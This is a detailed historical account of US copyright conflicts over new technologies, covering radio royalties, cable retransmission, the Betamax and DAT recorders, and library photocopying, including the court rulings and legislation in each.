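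By September 2026, neither the House nor the Senate committee had approved the current bill. Six senators had sponsored it, four of them from Tennessee and California. In July, Curtis LeGeyt, the head of the NAB, said of the negotiations, "There has been no movement", according to ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026). He blamed the record industry for offering only its own bill.

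Broadcasters have meanwhile been seeking a law that would require carmakers to put AM radio in every new car. Coats (2026), in *Senate Vote Awaits as House Passes AM Radio Act*, reports that the bill had 370 cosponsors across the two chambers by July and that the House passed it in September. Some supporters of the royalty tried to link the two measures, but LeGeyt said the idea was gaining little support.

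The newest pressure to pass the bill comes from the European Commission's move to reverse a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court. The ruling required European countries to pay American performers for airplay, even though American stations don't pay performers. Houghton (2026) reports in *58 Music Icons Demand Action As $300M US Royalty Cut Looms* that the reversal could cut American royalties by nearly $300 million a year, and that 58 artists and groups have urged Congress to pass the bill.

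The threat gives record companies and performers a stronger case, but it costs American stations nothing. In the 1960s, foreign royalties were also an argument for protecting recordings, but Congress acted only after the record industry stopped asking broadcasters to pay. Supporters of the current bill hope to attach it to a larger package before the session ends. If they fail, it expires on January 3, 2027, and they will have to start again in the next Congress.

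## Cable television and the broadcasters, 1960 to 1976

In the disputes over radio, broadcasters wanted to use other people's music without paying for it. Cable television put them on the opposite side. Cable companies received broadcasters' programmes over the air and sold them to households without paying the stations or the film studios.

Early cable systems served towns where rooftop antennas worked badly. A company put a large antenna on a hill, amplified the signals and ran a cable along utility poles to each subscriber's television. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968) describes two such systems in Clarksburg and Fairmont, West Virginia. In 1960 they carried five stations from cities 52 to 82 miles away. About 13,000 of the two towns' 20,500 homes subscribed, at $3.75 to $5 a month, which works out to $585,000 to $780,000 a year in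 total. According to the trade magazine *Broadcasting Telecasting* (1958), the whole industry then had some 600 systems and took in about $20 million a year.

### Why broadcasters and film owners objected

Local stations feared losing viewers to the stations that cable brought in. Broadcasting Telecasting reported in 1958 that a station in Fairmont had closed twice while competing with cable, and that one in Helena, Montana, expected to close if a cable company imported programmes from Spokane. But a new station in Clarksburg was doing well despite 8,000 cable homes in the town. According to Broadcasting Telecasting's *CBS Views CATV* (1960), CBS had a narrower objection, to cable systems that duplicated the local station's programmes.

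Film owners objected because they sold films one city at a time, and a station paid more for a film if no other station in its area could show it. If a cable company in New Mexico carried a film from a Los Angeles station, a New Mexico station would pay less for that film because many of its viewers would already have seen it. The Los Angeles station would not pay more to make up the difference, because local advertisers such as car dealers gained nothing from reaching viewers in New Mexico. One study submitted to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses broadcasters, assumed that a first-run film lost 40% of its value without exclusivity.

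### *Fortnightly* and the antenna on the hill

United Artists Television had licensed films to all five stations that the West Virginia systems carried. None of the licences allowed cable carriage, and some expressly prohibited it. In 1960 the company sued the Fortnightly Corporation, which owned the systems, for performing its films in public without permission. The NAB and ASCAP, old opponents over radio fees, both filed briefs supporting United Artists. The cable industry's trade association supported Fortnightly.

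The trial court and the appeals court ruled for United Artists. The appeals court held that Fortnightly had done enough to bring about the viewing of the films to count as a performer. In June 1968 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by five votes to one. Justice Stewart rejected the appeals court's test because a shop that sells television sets also does a great deal to bring about viewing but is not considered a performer of the programmes.

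Stewart looked at what the cable system did for its customers. He started from a rule: "Broadcasters perform. Viewers do not perform." Someone who puts an antenna on a hill and runs a wire home is still a viewer, and so are neighbours who share the cost. A cable system differed only in that a business owned the antenna. It did not choose or edit programmes as a broadcaster does, so Stewart classed it as a viewer, and Fortnightly owed nothing.

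Justice Fortas, dissenting, cited a 1931 case in which the Court held that a hotel performed music by piping a radio broadcast into its guests' rooms. He could not see how a cable system differed from the hotel's radio. He also thought Stewart's test covered too much, since a television camera in a theatre does the same job as a spectator's eye. The comparison with an antenna, he thought, no longer held once a system carried programmes beyond the area a station normally served.

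Fortas had the better argument on precedent. *CATV and Copyright Infringement* (Ciani, 1969) concludes that Fortnightly would almost inevitably have been liable under the earlier cases. But Stewart had a practical reason to confine the hotel case to its own facts, because following it would have made cable companies liable for years of conduct that nobody had previously treated as infringement. The government's lawyers suggested a compromise that would let cable systems freely carry stations within the stations' normal range but not beyond it. The majority replied that this was a job for Congress.

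### *Teleprompter* and distant stations

The next case tested whether the antenna comparison still applied when a signal was carried hundreds of miles. CBS and several programme producers had sued Teleprompter, another cable company, in 1964 over its systems in five places. In one, Farmington, New Mexico, Teleprompter brought subscribers a Los Angeles station over a 1,300-mile chain of relays.

In *Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Teleprompter Corporation*, the U.S. Court of Appeals made a cable system's liability depend on distance. A system owed nothing for a signal that an antenna in or near the town could pick up, but it performed the programmes it imported from farther away. In March 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this distinction six to three. Stewart, writing again for the majority, said that distance raised the cost of reception without changing what the system did. Teleprompter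 chose which stations to carry, but then passed on whatever they broadcast. It had also begun to make its own programmes and sell advertising, which Stewart treated as a separate business.

The majority was less convincing on the economics. Stewart reasoned that cable would enlarge a film's audience, and that stations would pay more for the film because advertisers pay according to audience size. The appeals court had found no evidence of this and thought the opposite was more consistent with common sense. Stewart answered that proof of harm would have "very little relevance" to whether a cable system performs.

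Justice Douglas, joined by Chief Justice Burger, called the imports piracy. He compared Teleprompter to a network affiliate relaying the network's programmes from a distant city, but without a licence. Justice Blackmun would have kept the appeals court's distinction. The dissenters were closer to the facts in a case like Farmington, since no household would have built that chain of relays for itself.

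### The freeze in the large cities

Cable companies owed no royalties, but they still could not expand as they liked. The FCC at first said it had no authority over cable. It reversed that position in the 1960s, and in June 1968, a week before *Fortnightly*, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to regulate the industry.

According to the FCC's history of its rules in *Federal Communications Commission Reports* (1972), from March 1966 a cable company needed a hearing before it could bring a distant station into any of the 100 largest television markets, where most Americans lived. The FCC singled out these markets because new independent stations had the best chance of surviving there. The hearing was to determine whether importing the station was consistent with the "healthy maintenance" of local broadcasting.

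The hearings were slow and complicated. In December 1968, six months after the broadcasters' side lost *Fortnightly*, the FCC suspended the hearings and put off most requests until it had new rules. It proposed that a cable company in a large market should get the distant station's consent for each programme. A cable company in Owensboro, Kentucky, tried this as an experiment. It got some programmes free and paid for others, including professional basketball games, but two networks and a number of stations and programme owners refused. Some suppliers said they could not consent because others controlled the music in their programmes.

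The FCC eventually abandoned the proposal, but hearings remained suspended until 1972. The Justice Department criticised the FCC for overprotecting broadcasters, and one of the department's officials called the FCC's plans "an elaborate scheme of social engineering".

### The agreement of November 1971

By 1971 each industry had enough influence to block a copyright bill it disliked. In a statement attached to the FCC's *Cable Television Report and Order* (1972), chairman Dean Burch explained why they were ready to bargain anyway. *Teleprompter* was still before the trial court, and both cable companies and broadcasters were afraid of losing it. In August the FCC had also sent Congress a plan to let some distant stations into the large markets, and Burch told the industries that he would go ahead with it if they could not agree on an alternative.

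He and the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy then brokered a deal between the cable association, two broadcasters' groups and a major group of programme suppliers.

| Party | What it feared in 1971 | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Cable companies | Losing *Teleprompter* and staying out of the large cities | A limited number of distant stations in the 100 largest markets |
| Film and programme owners | More free use of their work | Exclusive sales in the large markets, and cable's support for a law on payment |
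| Broadcasters | The August plan, followed by a cable victory in *Teleprompter* | More protection against imported copies of programmes they had bought |

The FCC adopted the terms in February 1972, and the new rules took effect on March 31. Burch thought the copyright owners were happiest with the deal and the broadcasters by far the least happy. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson objected that the negotiators had met in private under White House auspices, with no one representing the public or small stations. He said the other commissioners then had to accept or reject the deal as a whole. Burch replied that they had debated every detail before voting. Commissioner Robert Bartley voted for the rules but called them "another freeze in many markets".

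### Section 111 and the 1976 act

The cable dispute was by then delaying a revision of the entire copyright law. Congress had authorised studies for a new act in 1955, and the House passed a bill in 1967 after removing the section on cable, partly because members wanted the committee responsible for communications to handle it. The bill then stalled in the Senate. Later bills failed too, apparently because so many interests had a stake in the cable provisions. Cable operators disagreed among themselves about one of these provisions, and Searle (1970), in *Public Relations and Propaganda*, accused the NAB's publicists of trying to widen the split.

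The 1971 agreement did not settle what cable companies would pay. *Cable Television in an Identity Crisis, Whitehead Tells California Convention* (1972) reports that a year later the head of the White House telecommunications office was still calling copyright an issue "of immediate importance". After *Teleprompter*, film owners could no longer hope to win payment in court. Cable companies had won the right to carry distant stations for free, but the FCC still decided how many they could carry in large cities. It had also warned that it would have to reconsider parts of the 1972 rules if Congress did not pass a copyright law. For cable companies, a modest fee was therefore worth paying if it made the rules more secure and reassured investors.

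According to the U.S. Copyright Office (1992), a final agreement between the cable and film industries got the cable licence passed and allowed the rest of copyright reform to proceed. President Ford signed the Copyright Act in October 1976, 16 years after United Artists sued and 21 years after the revision began. Among other changes, the act wrote fair use into the statute for the first time and extended copyright to fifty years after the author's death. Litman describes the overall bargain as giving copyright owners broad rights, including over uses not yet invented, and giving narrow exceptions to the industries that took part in the talks.

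Congress reversed both Supreme Court rulings by defining a performance broadly enough to include cable retransmission. The Court later called this reversal one of the act's primary purposes in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), a case about a company that sent broadcasts to subscribers over the internet. But section 111 of the act gave cable companies a compulsory licence, like the one Congress had given makers of piano rolls in 1909. A cable system that paid a fee based on its revenue could carry any station the FCC allowed, without the film owner's permission.

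Larger systems paid a percentage of their receipts from carrying broadcasts: 0.675% for the first distant independent station, 0.425% for each of the next three and 0.2% for each one after that. A distant network affiliate or educational station counted as a quarter of an independent station. Small systems paid less, under a simpler formula.

For example, a cable system with 10,000 subscribers who each paid $7 a month would have collected $420,000 in each six-month reporting period. If it imported two independent stations, it would have owed 1.1% of that, or $4,620, which is less than eight cents per subscriber per month. A third station would have added $1,785. A system of this size that imported nothing would still have owed the minimum of 0.675%, or $2,835.

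The money went into a pool for the owners of imported non-network programmes. The act created a small agency, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, to divide the pool among film studios, sports leagues, music societies and other claimants. The arrangement was probably a good deal for cable companies. After the FCC dropped its limits on distant stations in 1980, the tribunal set a rate of 3.75% for each newly permitted station. At that rate, the third station in the example would have cost $15,750. Broadcasters gained little direct income from section 111, and Congress did not let them charge cable systems for their signals until 1992.

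### How long the freeze delayed cable

The FCC admitted in 1972 that its years of deliberation had "necessarily delayed the substantial benefits of cable to the public". It also said uncertainty over copyright was making it harder for cable companies to raise capital. Lynn, who studied pay television, writes that Congress and the FCC often acted on behalf of cable's opponents and so prolonged its "embryonic period" until the 1970s.

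Cable grew faster nationally after the 1966 rules than before them, with about 650,000 subscribers in 1960, 1.3 million in 1965 and 4.5 million in 1970. Much of this growth was in smaller towns, where the restrictions were lighter. In 1970 only about one in thirteen American homes with a television had cable, compared with more than six in ten homes in Clarksburg and Fairmont a decade earlier. The freeze explains only part of that gap, because people in most cities could already get several stations with an ordinary antenna.

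Cable added about 750,000 subscribers a year from 1970 to 1972 and nearly 1.3 million a year in the three years after the freeze. The increase suggests that the freeze had held cable back, though the industry was already growing and the 1972 rules were still restrictive. The freeze probably mattered most in medium-sized cities. Burch found that 28 of the 50 largest markets had at most one independent station, which gave viewers there good reason to pay for more channels.

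In New York and Los Angeles, viewers already had so many stations that Burch doubted a few more would persuade them to buy cable. Cable needed channels of its own, and these began to spread nationally in 1975, when Home Box Office started sending films to cable systems by satellite. The number of cable subscribers doubled from 16 million in 1980 to 32 million in 1985, after the FCC had removed its limits on distant stations.

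The freeze therefore probably delayed cable in medium-sized cities by most of the six years from 1966 to 1972, and in the largest cities by less. The delay may have been longer, since companies might have started cable channels earlier if cable had had more subscribers in the cities. Film owners lost the copyright argument in both Supreme Court cases, but before either ruling the FCC had imposed the restrictions that slowed cable.

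## Home video recorders and digital audio tape

Piano-roll makers, radio stations and cable companies all used other people's work in their own businesses, so a court or Congress could order them to pay for it. Home recorders are different because the customers, not the manufacturer, do the copying, and they make no money from it. Wu argues that since 1976 copyright owners have mostly faced alliances like this one, between companies whose products make copying possible and ordinary people who use them to infringe. It was hard to sue millions of viewers, so the film studios tried to stop sales of the recorders.

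### The suit against the Betamax

Sony began selling the Betamax, a machine that recorded television programmes on cassettes, in November 1975. Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued the next year. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), they asked for damages, a share of Sony's profits and an order to stop Sony making or selling the recorder, but sought nothing from the recorder's owners. They argued that people infringed copyright when they taped films from television, and that Sony was secondarily liable because it had sold them the means.

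The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. A 1984 Congressional Research Service briefing explains that the judge looked back to 1971, when Congress gave sound recordings copyright protection but chose not to interfere with home taping because enforcement would have invaded people's privacy. The judge thought the same exemption applied to video, and that home taping was fair use in any case.

In October 1981 a federal appeals court in California reversed the ruling. The court found no exemption for home video recording in the 1976 act and held that fair use does not cover a copy that serves the same purpose as the original, so Sony was liable. The judges left the remedy to the trial court but suggested that it might resolve the conflict by creating a compulsory licence. Americans owned about 3 million video recorders by then, and the decision meant that everyone who had taped a copyrighted programme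 without permission had infringed copyright.

### A levy or an exemption

Two days later Senator Dennis DeConcini and Representative Stanford Parris introduced bills to exempt private recording. In December Senator Charles Mathias proposed to keep the exemption but charge manufacturers a royalty on every recorder and blank tape. The Copyright Royalty Tribunal, which already divided the cable fees, would set the amount. Representative Don Edwards introduced a similar bill in the House, and in March 1982 he and Mathias extended their proposals to audio recorders. According to *Consumer Rights v. Studio Greed*, a flyer at the Reagan Library, the exemption bills had nine cosponsors in the Senate and more than 60 in the House.

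The appeals court's ruling also led to the creation of a lobby, the Home Recording Rights Coalition. Schwartz (2020), who was its lawyer, recalls in *Statement of Robert S. Schwartz* that leaders of the Consumer Federation of America contacted Sony and the electronics manufacturers' trade group, and that together they formed the coalition. Manufacturers paid for the work. Video shops had their own reason to help, because the levy bill would also have required the copyright owner's permission to rent out a cassette. Their business depended on the existing rule that whoever buys a copy may rent it to others.

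Both sides had broad support in the briefs filed with the U.S. Supreme Court. Other manufacturers, including Hitachi, Toshiba and General Electric, backed Sony, along with Sears, the American Library Association, a group of educators and a consumers' council from Virginia. Film, book and music companies backed the studios, as did CBS, the Writers Guild and the union of stage employees. Record companies expected the outcome to affect music taping too.

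At House hearings in April 1982, Jack Valenti, the president of the Motion Picture Association of America, backed the levy. He argued that an exemption without payment would unconstitutionally take the studios' property. Charles Ferris, speaking for the coalition, replied that viewers gained a great deal from recorders and that copyright owners had lost nothing. The economist Nina Cornell warned that collecting and dividing the money would require a costly new regulatory programme. Testimony from Eugene Kummel, the chairman of the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, also helped the coalition's case. The studios feared that viewers would cut out the commercials that paid for television, but Kummel said most people would not bother, and that advertisers would keep paying for audiences that included people who taped programmes.

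Lobbyists on both sides expected some kind of law that year, but none passed. The Supreme Court agreed in June to hear the case. In 1983 Mathias and Edwards proposed a bill that let the industries negotiate the royalty themselves and sent them to arbitration if they failed, but Congress did not pass that either. The record industry also campaigned unsuccessfully for a levy on audio equipment. Rosenblatt and Singer report that the levy would have been up to 25% of a tape recorder's wholesale price and would have raised the price of a good 90-minute cassette by about 30%.

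### What the Supreme Court decided

According to Samuelson, 5 million American households had video recorders by the time the case was before the Supreme Court. The justices heard it in January 1983, could not finish their work that term and heard it again in October. On January 17, 1984, they ruled for Sony, five to four.

Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, had to decide when a seller of copying equipment is liable for what buyers do with it. The Copyright Act did not address this, so he borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company that sells an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses is not liable if a customer uses it to infringe a patent. Otherwise, a patent owner could control the sale of products the patent does not cover. Stevens saw the same danger in letting two studios decide whether anyone could buy a video recorder. He held that selling copying equipment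 is lawful if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

The word "capable" made this test generous to sellers, who could be protected even if many customers infringed. Later rulings denied that protection to companies that encourage infringement. The studios relied on a 1911 case in which the Court held a film company liable for selling an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur* to distributors. Stevens answered that the film company had supplied the infringing work itself, whereas Sony supplied only a machine and had no contact with the buyer after the sale.

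The Betamax still needed a substantial lawful use, and Stevens found one in "time-shifting", or recording a programme to watch it once later. Some copyright owners allowed this. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object to home recording, and Sony's survey found that sports made up 7.3% of all Betamax use. The two studios owned well under 10% of television programming and could not speak for other copyright owners.

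Stevens also held that time-shifting is fair use even when the copyright owner objects. The viewer makes no money from the copy, and the broadcaster has already invited the viewer to watch the whole programme free. For a noncommercial use like this, he put the burden on the copyright owner to show that harm was likely. The studios could not show this. They admitted they had suffered no harm so far, and their experts conceded at trial that time-shifting alone would cause "not a great deal of harm". In Sony's survey, more than 80% of recorder owners watched at least as much regular television as before.

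Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought fair use should protect productive copying, such as a scholar's quotations from earlier work, because it gives the public something new. He knew of no case that had excused copying a work solely for the copier's own benefit. Stevens gave more weight to whether a copy caused harm than to whether it added something new. That approach hurt the studios, which had little chance to collect evidence of harm because they had sued within about a year of the Betamax's launch and gone to trial when few people owned one.

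Stevens did not decide whether building a library of tapes was fair use, although surveys by both sides had found that many owners were also doing this. He invited Congress to take a fresh look but said it was not the Court's "job to apply laws that have not yet been written".

The studios now needed a new statute, and they would have had to persuade Congress to raise the price of a machine that millions of voters owned. Congress never put a levy on video recorders, and it did not regulate their design until 1998, when it required VHS machines, which used the rival format to Betamax, to respond to one anti-copying signal. Schwartz, who helped to negotiate the provision, calls it a solution to yesterday's problems that soon became obsolete. The last legal change that mattered for home video recording was therefore the first high-court ruling, which came about eight years after the Betamax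 went on sale.

### Valenti's forecast

Valenti's testimony of April 12, 1982 is the best-known failed forecast in these disputes. Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) notes that he was arguing for a charge on recorders and blank tapes, most of which came from Japanese firms. Copyhype (2011) collects later quotations from the testimony. "We are going to bleed and bleed and hemorrhage," Valenti said, unless Congress protected the industry. When a lobbyist called the video recorder the best friend American film producers ever had, Valenti replied that it was to them as "the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone".

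Valenti's forecast can be fairly tested because he predicted what would happen if Congress did nothing, and Congress did nothing. Home video became the studios' largest source of income. A group of Canadian telephone and cable companies, quoted by Copyhype, described it in 2009 as the mainstay of studio revenue from the 1980s into the 2000s. A 2005 article in *The Times Magazine*, also quoted there, makes the same point about video rentals. Both sources were criticising the entertainment industry, but they were right about studio revenue.

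Valenti had been thinking about people who taped films from television, but the money came from people using the same machine to play cassettes that the studios had made. That market already existed, and the Supreme Court listed prerecorded tapes in its 1984 opinion among the ways the studios could sell their films. The studios also misjudged the rental shops that were building the market for them, and supported bills that would have let copyright owners control rentals.

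The forecast was wrong, but a levy might still have done little harm, since people would probably have bought recorders and rented films even if each machine had cost somewhat more. Some viewers must have kept a film on tape instead of buying it, but the studios earned so much from cassettes that any loss from home taping was hard to notice.

### Digital audio tape before it had users

A copy of a vinyl record on an ordinary cassette sounds worse than the record, and a copy of that copy sounds worse still, but digital recordings can be copied repeatedly without losing quality. Record companies had released compact discs without encryption since 1982, and by 1988 they were selling 400 million a year. By then it was too late to add encryption, because tens of millions of existing players would have been unable to play the new discs.

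Digital audio tape (DAT), which Sony introduced in 1987, let people make perfect copies of compact discs. Early that year, Senator Al Gore and Representative Henry Waxman introduced bills to require every digital recorder to contain a device that blocked copying, and CBS Records developed a system meant to prevent all digital copying of its music. The bills failed, but record companies also threatened to sue, and manufacturers largely kept DAT recorders out of American shops until 1990.

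*Sony* gave the manufacturers less protection than they might have hoped. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992) reports that electronics companies said the decision covered virtually all home taping, while songwriters, publishers and record companies said it covered only video recordings made to watch later. DAT was harder to defend than the Betamax because its most common use would have been to make permanent copies of music. A manufacturer that lost in court might owe enough in damages to bankrupt it.

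Neither side wanted to take the risk. Record and electronics companies met in Athens and agreed to let people copy a disc but not copy the copy. The compromise gave songwriters and music publishers no royalty. In 1990 the songwriter Sammy Cahn and several publishers sued Sony to keep DAT recorders off the market. The manufacturers then accepted a levy as well, and the parties took the agreement to Congress. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992), a subcommittee held a hearing on the resulting bill in February 1992. The bill became law that October.

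### The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992

The act has three main parts: a copy control, a levy and an exemption for consumers.

Every digital audio recorder for home use must contain the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. This circuit checks the incoming digital signal for whether anyone claims copyright in the music and whether the source is an original. If someone plays a copyrighted compact disc, the recorder copies it and marks the tape as a copy. Another digital recorder will detect that mark and will not record from the tape. An owner can therefore make many tapes from one disc but cannot make digital copies of those tapes. The system has a gap, because a recorder treats music from an analogue connection as an original.

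The first company to make or import a product and sell it in the United States pays the levy. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 10. Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media* sets the levy on a recorder at 2% of the manufacturer's or import price, with a minimum of $1 and usually a maximum of $8. The levy on blank digital tapes and discs is 3%, with no minimum or maximum.

| Product | Manufacturer's or import price | Calculation | Levy |
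|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap recorder | $40 | 2% is $0.80, below the minimum | $1.00 |
| Mid-priced recorder | $300 | 2% | $6.00 |
| Expensive recorder | $600 | 2% is $12, above the maximum | $8.00 |
| Blank tape | $5 | 3% | $0.15 |

A customer who bought the $300 recorder and forty blank tapes would generate $12 in royalties. Before administrative costs, record companies would get $4.61, featured artists $3.07, music publishers and songwriters $2 each, and backing musicians and singers the remaining 32 cents. The levy on the recorder was much smaller than those in earlier proposals for audio equipment. At 25%, the same machine would have cost its maker $75.

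In return, nobody may sue a company for making or selling these recorders, or a consumer for using one to copy music noncommercially. Congress gave the same protection to analogue recorders, including cassette decks, without charging a levy or requiring a copy control. The statute was the first to expressly protect people who taped music at home.

Rosenblatt and Singer nevertheless end their count for home taping with the *Sony* decision, 18 years after cassettes became a mass-market format for music in 1966. They leave out the 1992 act because it had virtually no effect on the industry. That is reasonable if only financial effects matter, but the act removed a legal risk that cassette users had faced for decades. Including it would bring the total to 26 years.

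### How computers escaped the act

DAT never became a consumer format for music. Recording studios used it, and companies used the tapes to back up computer data. The act mattered little after that because the next popular way to copy music was on a computer, and Congress had exempted computers.

Computer companies had lobbied for the exclusion of computers. The bill that the Senate committee approved in June 1992 did not contain it, but the final act did, through its definition of a "digital musical recording". The act applies to devices that can copy such recordings, and an object that holds computer programs does not normally count as one. A compact disc of songs qualifies, but a computer's hard drive does not, even if it holds the same songs. Computers also fall outside the act because recording music is not their primary purpose.

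The record industry tested this definition in *RIAA v. Diamond*. Diamond Multimedia sold the Rio, a portable player that held a few songs in the MP3 format, which shrinks music files, making them easier to store and send. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, sued in 1998 because the Rio had no approved copy control and Diamond paid no levy. In 1999 the federal appeals court in California ruled for Diamond. It held that the act did not apply because the Rio copied songs from a hard drive, which was not a digital musical recording as the act defined it.

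Other manufacturers could now sell music players without a levy or a copy control. The definition still protected new devices two decades later. In January 2020, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for carmakers and their suppliers in a case about in-car systems that recorded music. Schwartz says nobody had envisioned that function in 1992.

The exclusion also left people who copied music on a computer without clear statutory protection, because the consumer exemption covers only analogue recorders and the digital ones that the act regulates. Computer users had to rely on fair use, as Betamax owners had before 1984.

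### Why the two recorders fared so differently

Sony won the Betamax case outright, while Congress imposed a levy and a copy control on DAT recorders before most Americans had seen one. An obvious explanation is that video recorders were more popular. A levy on them would have raised the price of something that voters already owned and liked. Few people would have noticed a levy on DAT, and it had no large group of users to object to the copy control.

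But the cases differed in other ways. Time-shifting was easier to defend than permanent copying, and digital copies worried the record companies more than analogue ones did. Sony's interests had also changed, because it bought CBS Records in 1988 and now had music to protect. The legal delay can't fully explain why DAT failed, because the format did not become popular with consumers in Japan either, where it had been on sale since 1987.

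Cassette decks are a better comparison with DAT, because people also used them to make permanent copies of music. A federal study found by 1980 that a fifth of Americans taped music at home, and a later one found that four in ten did. The record companies failed to get a levy on cassette decks in the 1980s, and in 1992 Congress exempted people who used the decks from lawsuits without imposing a levy. Cassettes made poorer copies than DAT, which may explain part of the difference in treatment. But cassettes were the more serious threat in 1992, because people were actually using them.

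## Photocopiers and the scanning of library books

Libraries photocopied journal articles openly and kept count of the copies, so publishers knew whom to sue, whereas copyright owners could rarely find or sue the people who taped music and films at home.

Williams & Wilkins, a family-owned publisher of medical journals in Baltimore, sued the US government in February 1968. The U.S. Court of Claims' opinion in *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973) describes large-scale copying. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research organisation, bought two subscriptions to each of the four journals in the case. These could not meet its researchers' demand, so its library photocopied articles for them. In 1970 the library filled 85,744 requests, totalling about 930,000 pages, and spent about as much on photocopying as on journals. A second government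 library, the National Library of Medicine, sent other institutions about 120,000 free copies in 1968. About 12% of its requests came from private or commercial organisations, including drug companies.

### A tie in the Supreme Court

A trial judge found the government liable, but in 1973 the full Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, ruled four to three that the copying was fair use. Judge Davis, writing for the majority, noted that both libraries normally limited each request to one copy of a single article up to about 50 pages long. He also found no proof of harm. Subscriptions to all four journals had grown between 1958 and 1969, and the publisher's chairman had based his claim of losses on "general business common sense" instead of a study.

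The publisher admitted that stopping the copying would have hurt medical research. It kept no regular stock of back issues, and few scientists would subscribe to a journal for an occasional article. Libraries had been photocopying for decades with little complaint. In 1935 a book publishers' association made a "gentlemen's agreement" that let libraries make single copies for scholars.

Williams & Wilkins said it would license the copying for a reasonable royalty. Davis replied that a court could not order a publisher to grant licenses. If he ruled for the publisher, journal owners could try to stop photocopying at every library outside the government. He preferred to let the copying continue until Congress chose a compromise, and hoped the ruling would be only a "holding operation".

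Judge Nichols dissented, objecting that the libraries benefited enormously from the journals but refused to pay more than the price of two subscriptions. He predicted that people would take the ruling to mean "a copyright holder has no rights a library is bound to respect". Laboratorium's *Which Would Mean the Libraries Are the Slaveholders?* (2011) reprints the passage.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* (1975), authors, songwriters and magazine publishers filed briefs supporting Williams & Wilkins. So did the American Chemical Society, a scientists' organisation that also publishes journals. Library associations and the National Education Association supported the government, as the American Medical Association had in the lower court. Justice Blackmun took no part, and the other eight justices split evenly. The tie left the ruling for the libraries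 in place but set no national precedent.

### The library exemption and a market for photocopies

Congress was then revising the whole copyright law. Educators and librarians wanted a broad exemption, while publishers and authors wanted every copy to require a licence. Samuelson calls the fight an "absolute war" in her talk, printed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026).

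In the 1976 act, Congress confirmed the owner's right to control copies but created an exemption for libraries, section 108, according to the Justice Department memorandum *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials Invariably is a "Fair Use"* (Moss, 1999). A qualifying library may give a user a single copy of an article if the copying has no commercial purpose. Libraries may also supply copies to one another, but not so many that they replace a subscription.

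Congress left that limit vague. The National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which Congress had set up in 1974, issued guidelines that let a library obtain up to five copies a year of articles from the last five years of any one journal. A library that wanted a sixth would have to subscribe, pay for permission or find some other legal ground. Samuelson recounts that CONTU saw no need for Congress to require licences, because publishers were doing well. It hoped a voluntary system would develop.

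Publishers, authors and users founded the Copyright Clearance Center in 1977, after congressional committees recommended an efficient way to license photocopying. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc*, the trial ruling in the next big photocopying case, Leval (1992) explains why the system was necessary. To get permission for one article, a scientist had to write to the publisher, wait for a price and write again to accept it. A two-dollar royalty could easily cost hundreds of dollars to arrange, so almost everyone copied without asking.

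From 1978 a company could copy any article in a journal registered with the Copyright Clearance Center, report the copy afterward and pay the fee printed on the article's first page. Companies disliked the paperwork. They also worried that the reports would show competitors what they were researching, so the centre stopped asking which articles they had copied. In 1983 it added an annual licence, which allowed unlimited internal copying for a fee based on a sample of the company's copying and its number of employees. By January 1991 more than 100 corporations had this licence, including Exxon, Mobil and nine other oil companies. The pay-per-copy service and the annual licence had together collected about $27 million by the end of 1989.

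### *Texaco* and the circularity problem

Texaco, another oil company, used only the pay-per-copy service. In 1985 six journal publishers, backed by the Association of American Publishers, sued it for copying far more than it reported. Patry (1995), who had represented the publishers early in the case, writes in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc* that they also wanted to push large companies toward the annual licence. Texaco denied underreporting and said any unreported copying was fair use.

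Texaco employed 400 to 500 scientists and engineers. To avoid searching everyone's files, the two sides agreed to pick one scientist at random and try the fair use question on eight items in his files. The scientist picked was Donald Chickering, a chemical engineer who had copied all eight from the *Journal of Catalysis*. Permission for the eight would have cost at most $24, but the ruling would affect industrial laboratories across the country.

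Leval ruled for the publishers in 1992, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld the decision two to one in 1994. Texaco was copying whole articles to help it make money, whereas the NIH was a public body. Leval also held that the clearance centre had removed the main reason for the 1973 decision, because scientists no longer had to choose between copying without permission and doing without the articles. A ruling for the publishers would therefore not hold back research.

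Texaco had a serious objection to counting lost licence fees as harm, which lawyers call the circularity problem. A publisher loses fees only if the copier owed them, and the copier owes them only if the copying is not fair use. A court that counts the lost fees therefore assumes that the copying was not fair use, which is the question it has to decide. The Court of Claims had refused to count Williams & Wilkins's lost royalties for this reason. If lost fees always counted, any copyright owner could weaken a fair use defence by offering a licence.

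Leval agreed that nobody needs a licence for fair use. But he pointed out that Texaco's best arguments, that everyone copied this way and that research would suffer if they had to stop, both depended on there being no convenient licence. His reply is not circular, because it concerns the harm of forbidding the copying and does not assume that Texaco owed anyone a fee.

Leval's reply works less well for the publishers' losses, because he also counted the fees they would have earned as harm. The appeals court relied heavily on those fees too, but tried to limit the circularity by counting only income from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Judge Jacobs, dissenting, thought the reasoning was still circular, because a full market for photocopying licences would form only if courts first rejected Texaco's fair use defence.

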